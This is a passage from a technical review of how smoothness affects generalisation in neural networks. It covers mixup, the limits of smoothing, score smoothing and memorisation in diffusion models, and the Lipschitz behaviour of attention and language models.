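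The pattern suggests that these methods may all help by making the function smoother. But each method also changes other things, such as which minimum training reaches, and one regulariser, dropout, can improve accuracy while making the function steeper. The direct penalty is a better test because it targets only the slope, and its effect on accuracy varied between experiments.

### Mixup

Mixup changes what the network learns between its training points. It picks two training examples at random and trains on a weighted average of both the inputs and the labels:

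x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Suppose a two-pixel image of a cat is (0.2, 0.8), one of a dog is (0.6, 0.4), and the cat image's weight, λ, is 0.7. The mixed image is (0.32, 0.68), and its label is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. For each pair, λ is a random number from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the mixtures are at least 90 per cent one image.

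Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, prove that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on modified data, where every input and label is moved part of the way towards the training-set average and then given random noise. With α = 1, they move a quarter of the way, so with ten equally common classes, the label becomes 0.775 for the correct class instead of 1, and 0.025 for each of the others. The network can fit that label with a gap of only about 3.4 between the correct class's logit and each of the others, whereas with an ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Mixup therefore discourages overconfidence as well as steep slopes. Carratino and colleagues also found that moving test images towards the average in the same way improved accuracy.

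The noise then affects the input and the label together. Write δ for the change in the input and e for the matching change in the label. Under squared loss, once the network fits the shrunken data, their expansion leaves a penalty proportional to the average of

‖e − Jδ‖²

where Jδ is the change in output that the slope predicts. Input noise alone would have e = 0 and would favour a slope of zero. Mixup favours a slope that matches the change in the labels. Between an input of 0 with label 0 and an input of 1 with label 1, the best slope is 1. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) uses a similar expansion to connect mixup with both robustness and generalisation.

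Zhang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at points between pairs of training images. Networks trained with mixup had smaller gradients there and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. The smaller gradients may partly reflect less confident outputs.

### What mixup gains, and why

Mixup lowered the test error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6 to 21.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it improved a ResNet-50 by 0.2 percentage points after 90 epochs and by 1.5 after 200. On spoken commands, it lowered the error of a VGG-11 from 4.6 to 3.4 per cent but raised that of a smaller network from 10.3 to 11.3 per cent.

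Zhang and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test error of the ResNet-18 with weak and strong weight decay.

| Training | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Gaussian input noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 5.53% | 5.04% |
| Mixed inputs, label of the closer image | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary inputs, slightly softened labels | 5.25% | 5.02% |
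| Mixed inputs, softened labels | 4.98% | 5.06% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |

Softening labels (giving a fixed small share to the wrong classes), adding noise and mixing inputs each helped a little at best. Most of mixup's gain appeared only when the labels changed in step with the inputs. Mixing each image only with its near neighbours was also less effective, with an error of 4.98 per cent under weak weight decay. Mixup's gain therefore seems to come from how the output changes over the long distances between unrelated images, rather than from a flatter function around each image.

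The gains are much larger on noisy labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the final test error was 16.6 per cent with ordinary training and 6.4 per cent with mixup. The ordinary network had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels, but the mixup network's predictions differed from 86 per cent of them. Mixup helped by preventing the network from fitting the training labels exactly, so this result isn't evidence that a smoother exact fit is better.

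Mixup offers little protection against strong adversarial attacks. It reduced the error of ResNet-101s on ImageNet from 90.7 to 75.2 per cent under a one-step attack, but under a ten-step attack the error was above 99 per cent with or without mixup.

### When the mixed label is wrong

Mixup assumes that labels change linearly between examples. In the five-point example, mixing the inputs 1 and 3 equally gives the input 2 with label 0, but the training label at 2 is 1. This conflict discourages the network from fitting the training label, which is useful if that label is wrong but pushes the network away from the correct value if it is right.

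Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, use the term manifold intrusion for conflicts between a mixed example's label and the labels of the real data it resembles, typically when a mixture of two classes looks like a member of a third. They explain that these conflicts cause underfitting. Their method, AdaMixUp, trains two further networks, one to choose the mixing proportions and the other to detect conflicts. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead mixes only nearby examples, which avoids many conflicts but gives up some of the long-range mixing that helped on CIFAR-10.

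Two mixtures can also give the same input different labels. In the parity task with two bits, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the label 1, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the label −1. Mixing the first pair equally gives the input (½, ½) the label 1, and mixing the second pair equally gives it the label −1. Mixing can also produce wrong labels when the true function is curved. If the function is x², mixing the inputs −1 and 1 equally gives the input 0 a label of 1 instead of 0.

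Such conflicts can prevent a network from fitting even its original examples. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a data set on which minimising the mixup loss doesn't minimise the ordinary training loss, but also proves that under mild conditions it does.

Very long training can reverse the benefit of Mixup. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns of this in its title, and *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a U-shaped curve on many data sets, with performance worsening after a large number of epochs. The proposed explanation is that mixing adds noise to the labels, which networks fit after they learn the real patterns.

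### Too much smoothing

A network can be too smooth to be useful, as a constant function is. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) argue that smoothness often helps but that the usual methods impose it in the wrong places. They trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Penalising gradients near the data did not reduce accuracy. Spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by their operator norm and so keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, reduced accuracy severely. Raising the limit to 10 or enlarging the data mostly restored the fit.

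The effect of a slope limit depends on the scale of the data. If two points of different classes are 0.2 apart and the slope can't exceed 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.2. With scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the network gives each correct class a probability of only 52 per cent. If the inputs are multiplied by ten, the same limit allows scores of 1 and −1, which give 73 per cent. In principle, a slope of 1 is enough for perfect classification, because the distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, has a slope of 1 and the right sign everywhere. The lost accuracy must therefore come from how training works under the limit, or from restricting each layer separately.

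Gouk and colleagues saw similar underfitting when they fitted a network to the function sin(x) + ⅕cos(19x). With moderate limits, the network learned the slow wave but not the fast one. Leaving out the fast wave would help if it were noise, but here it was part of the true function. With a limit of 1 per layer, the network failed to learn even the slow wave, whose slope never exceeds 1.

Limiting a network's steepness over the whole input space also restricts the function where there are no data. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a constraint that keeps the network smooth among meaningless images may also remove useful steepness near real photographs. Rosca and colleagues also object that the usual distance between images is a poor measure of similarity. Closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 to make an 8 can change fewer pixels than shifting the 3 sideways,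 even though the shifted image is still a 3.

They also trained two MNIST classifiers at different learning rates. The classifiers differed in smoothness throughout training but not in test accuracy. On a task this easy, a network can evidently become smoother without becoming more accurate.

### A comparison from 2026

Work from 2026 does not show that smoothing reliably improves a network. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* tested a Jacobian penalty on six small data sets, each with 150 to 260 training examples. The networks had one or two hidden layers and no weight decay, so no other penalty affected the results. On four of the six data sets, the best network had no Jacobian penalty. Among networks that fitted their training data closely, the unpenalised ones did best on three. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since one test set had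 only 91 examples.

This result is surprising because smoothing should help most when data are scarce, as it did for Hoffman and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The penalty acted only at the training points, so the functions could still have been steep between them. Alternatively, gradient descent may already have produced functions about as smooth as these tasks required.

The paper's alternative to neural networks, a model built from products of one-dimensional curves, improved with smoothing on all six data sets. Such a model can fit every example with narrow bumps. These have very little Dirichlet energy when there are many inputs, so penalising the energy of the whole function does not remove them. The paper's method instead penalises slopes inside small cubes around the training points. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a cube that extends 0.1 in each direction covers about a ten-millionth of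 the space.

Even with this penalty, the curve-based models were less accurate than the best networks on five of the six data sets. In predicting the forces on a robot arm, the best network, which was trained without a penalty, had a relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.240 for the best smoothed alternative. How much smoothing improves a model depends on how rough its fits would otherwise be, and even a greatly improved model can predict worse than one that smoothing doesn't help.

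## What does smoothness do in diffusion and language models?

An image classifier can fit every training label and still predict well on new images, but a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, would only reproduce its training images if it fit its training objective perfectly. One leading explanation for how diffusion models generate new images is that they learn a smoother function than the exact solution to that objective. There is much less evidence on language models.

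### The exact score for two points

Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to the training images and teaching a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the score. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density, so it points towards more probable images. If the noise has variance t in each coordinate,

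score = (average clean image, given the noisy one − noisy image) / t

With a finite training set, this average has an exact formula. It is a weighted average of the training images, in which those closest to the noisy image count most. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the case of two training points on a line, at −1 and 1. The weighted average then simplifies to tanh(x/t), so

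score(x) = (tanh(x/t) − x) / t

At low noise, tanh(x/t) is almost a step from −1 to 1 at x = 0. With t = 0.01, a noisy value of 0.1 gives an estimate within a millionth of 1. Following this score takes every positive value to 1 and every negative value to −1, so the model can only return its two training points.

### How smoothing fills the gap

Chen replaces the step with a ramp. The estimate stays at −1 or 1 close to the training points and follows a straight line between them:

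estimate(x) = x / (1 − δ) when |x| is at most 1 − δ

Here δ shrinks in proportion to √t as the noise decreases. If δ is 0.1 when t is 0.01, a noisy value of 0.45 ends at 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, halfway between the centre and the training point, whereas the exact score would take it to 1. Values above 0.9 still end at 1.

Keeping a network's weights small makes it more likely to learn the ramp, for the same reason that it makes the tent more likely than the spike. At t = 0.01, the slope of the exact score changes by a total of 20,000, and the slope of the smoothed score by about 222. Chen proves that at low noise, the smoothed score's total change of slope is less than twice the minimum for a comparably close fit. Networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay, learned almost exactly the smoothed score's shape.

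However, the proof covers only very close fits. Chen's formulas imply that, with such fits, at most about 3 per cent of samples fall between the two points and the rest are copies. In the example with δ = 0.1, the fit is less close and about 16 per cent fall there. Smoothing therefore explains how new samples can arise, but most of a network's samples can be new only if it misses the exact score by more than the theorem allows.

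If the two points lie on a line in a space with many dimensions, smoothing spreads the samples along the line but not away from it. The score perpendicular to the line is already linear, so smoothing doesn't change it, and the noise in those directions still disappears. Stopping the exact process early would instead leave some noise in every direction. When Chen trained networks without weight decay on points spaced evenly around a circle, the samples fell along nearly straight lines between neighbouring points. The resulting polygon is close to the circle only if there are many training points.

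Two years earlier, Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, deliberately smoothed the exact score and generated samples without training a score network. They averaged the score over M small random shifts of the input, and proved that the samples approach averages of M training points, with repeats allowed. With two training points and M = 2, the samples can approach only the two points and their midpoint. For images, they worked in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates instead of averaging pixels.

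Too much smoothing can also make diffusion models generate impossible images. Scarvelis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aithal and colleagues that attributes some of these images to an overly smooth score. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) notes that smoothing can follow the shape of the data manifold, but only under suitable assumptions and in a suitable amount. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) traces copying to single training images that dominate the weighted average. Spreading the weights more evenly reduced copying while keeping image quality high.

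### New images first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a network can generate new images for a long time during training before it starts to copy its training images. They trained a U-Net (a convolutional network common in image generation) with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

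The network's image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs it trained on. It began to copy training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. The period in which it produces good new faces therefore grows with the data set. By these figures, there is no such period below roughly 330 photographs.

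Bonnaire and colleagues' explanation relies on spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions first. The slowly varying part of the exact score is close to the score of the true distribution. The rapidly varying part depends on the particular training images, and learning it takes longer when there are more of them. A solvable, simplified model with random, fixed hidden units has the same two time scales. Wider U-Nets reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. With enough data for its size, a network never copies its training images, because it can't represent the exact score.

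Other experiments confirm that the time before copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the data set, but their results differ on the effect of batch size. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that only the number of training steps mattered, from small batches to the full data set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying started. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million weights on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks started copying sooner, but their best images before that point were better.

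Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that models trained on huge data sets rarely copy their training examples because training stops long before copying would begin. But Bonnaire and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E do reproduce some of their training images. An average time to copying for the whole data set can therefore be misleading. In experiments on synthetic data without duplicates, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models copied the most typical examples first.

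Comparing training and test performance, as is usual, can also fail to detect copying. Marion and Wu measured how far the generated images as a group were from the training images and from the test images. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the model began to copy, because a set of copied training images resembles the test set about as much as the training set does. Both distances fell, rose and fell again during training. Marion and Wu could not explain this pattern and did not see it on ImageNet.

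### Novelty from a limited view

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute new images to two restrictions on convolutional networks rather than to a smoother score. The update to a pixel depends mainly on a small window around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. They derive the best possible score under these restrictions. Each window moves towards the most similar patch from any training image, so distant parts of one picture can come from different training images.

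For example, if the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, the exact score can generate only those two. With windows of 3 × 3 pixels, the restricted score can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

The theory predicts individual pictures. When both started from the same noise, its output explained a median of about 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in the output of the best-matching convolutional network on each of four data sets. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the window size, which shrinks as the image takes shape. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, which explains why the networks drew trousers with three legs. For a network that also used self-attention, the theory explained 77 per cent of the variation, while the exact score explained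 48 per cent.

This account doesn't require smoothing, since within its window each pixel follows a formula that changes as abruptly at low noise as the two-point score does. But a fixed architecture can't explain why Bonnaire and colleagues' network first generated new faces and later copied faces from its training data. Kamb and Ganguli note that their U-Net could in principle use the whole image for every pixel, so its small windows must come partly from training. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network might learn the local rule early and the exact score much later.

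### A rule that smoothing can't supply

Filling in between training points works only if the points in between are valid. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) used data where those points are not valid. Each sample has 36 values of 1 or −1, divided into groups, and every group must contain an even number of −1s. Changing one value breaks this rule, and the average of two samples usually contains zeros, which are not allowed.

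Diffusion models still learned the rule for small groups before they began to copy training samples. The rule took about ten times as long to learn with each additional group member, rising from about 1,000 steps for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four. The time before copying hardly depended on the rule but grew almost in proportion to the number of training samples. For groups of six, models trained on 2,048 samples began copying first and never learned the rule, but those trained on about 4,000 or more did learn it.

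Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in small GPT-style transformers, which generate values one at a time, as language models do with words. According to their fitted formulas, with 4,096 samples, copying starts at about 460,000 steps in the diffusion model and 6,700 in the transformer. The diffusion model gets fresh noise at every step, which probably delays copying, whereas the transformer is trained on the same sequences repeatedly.

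### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a list of numbers called an embedding. Self-attention then replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. In the simplest version, where every token is a single number, the new value of token i is

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with weights Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ)

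*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) shows why self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s. The first gives all three equal weight, so its new value is their average, 0. If the first token moves slightly, its new value moves about (1 + 2s²)/3 times as far. This factor is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100. It grows because, when the other two tokens are further apart, a smaller move is enough to shift nearly all the weight to one of them.

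The steepness of attention comes from the scores rather than from the softmax that turns them into weights. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the weights change by at most half as much as the scores, and it measured ratios just below one half in GPT-2 and Qwen3. The scores are products of inputs, so they change faster when the inputs are larger.

The square-root growth with text length mentioned earlier is a worst case for bounded inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured self-attention layers in BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so it about doubled when the text was 16 times as long. On inputs designed to be difficult, it grew as the square root, which would quadruple it for the same increase in length. Kim and colleagues compute the attention weights from distances between tokens instead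 of products. With some parameters shared, this version has a finite Lipschitz constant for any given text length, even on unbounded inputs.

### What smoothness means for words

Text can't change by a tiny amount as an image can, because no word is 1 per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers therefore usually measure smoothness on embeddings, which can change continuously, although most of the points they test don't correspond to any text. Small edits to a text can also reverse the correct answer, as adding "not" often does.

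In its last step, a language model scores each word by multiplying the word's embedding by a vector that summarises the preceding text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* points out that the length of the longest word embedding therefore limits how fast any score can change as this vector changes. But the vector itself may still change abruptly with the text.

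*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested the whole model by feeding it points between the embeddings of two words. Halfway between "apples" and "bananas", the model did not treat the input as a third word. Between "cats" and "dogs", the model still treated the input as an animal, but whether that animal meowed depended on how close the input was to "cats". Mixtures of logical operators such as "and" and "or" behaved like operators with partial truth values. These examples suggest that models behave sensibly between some pairs of words, but don't measure how steep the function is.

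Few papers measure slope directly. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) computes the Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian for Llama 3 on standard language tasks. The norms were smaller with the paper's own adaptation method than with ordinary fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. The paper rescales the norms to between 0 and 1, so we can't compare them with those of other models.

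### Transformers with a guaranteed limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, instead limited the steepness during training. They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each step and removed layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in ordinary transformers. A transformer layer normally adds its output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant even if the layer's own constant is 1, so twelve layers could multiply it by 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average of input and output, which avoids the growth as long as each layer's constant is at most 1.

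A model with 2 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60 per cent of held-out tokens in Shakespeare's text. It had a lower loss than a larger standard model, though the larger model may have been poorly tuned. The table shows models with 145 million weights trained on internet text.

| Limit on each matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy on held-out tokens | Largest activation |
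|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, rescaling the whole matrix | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much text and a bound so large that it guarantees nothing useful. The bound is calculated layer by layer from the matrix norms. This method greatly overestimates the slopes of image networks, and the small activations suggest that it does so here too. The experiment shows that keeping the guaranteed bound small with this method made text prediction worse. But Newhouse and colleagues did not report the models' actual slopes, so a transformer that predicts text well might still be fairly smooth on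 real text.

The limits did make training more stable, and the modified transformer failed to train without them. In November 2026, *Scaling Makes It Possible* reported that a Lipschitz constraint in the optimiser helped language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of human ones. Stability may also explain this result. Theory is developing too, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites recent self-attention layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

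### Most language models don't interpolate

Large language models usually don't fit every training example, unlike most of the image classifiers discussed earlier. An exact fit is often impossible because the same opening words can continue differently in different documents, and a model can rank only one next word first for any given opening.

Language models also have limited storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight. By that estimate, the 145-million-weight transformers in the table could store about 520 million bits, or 0.75 bits for each of 700 million training tokens. The ordinary transformer's loss on held-out text is equivalent to 4.7 bits per token, so it could have stored only a fraction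 of its training text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates a lower capacity, about 0.78 bits per weight, for another family of small transformers.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until they run out of capacity, then memorise less of each example as they begin to generalise. A language model may therefore be smooth because it can't fit the details of its data, like the networks too narrow to fit their wrong labels, and not because it fits the data exactly with a smooth function. Results on interpolating classifiers are more likely to apply when a model is trained for many passes over a small data set, as Wang and colleagues' transformers were. No experiment described here has trained language models of different sizes in this way and measured their slopes on either side of the interpolation threshold.
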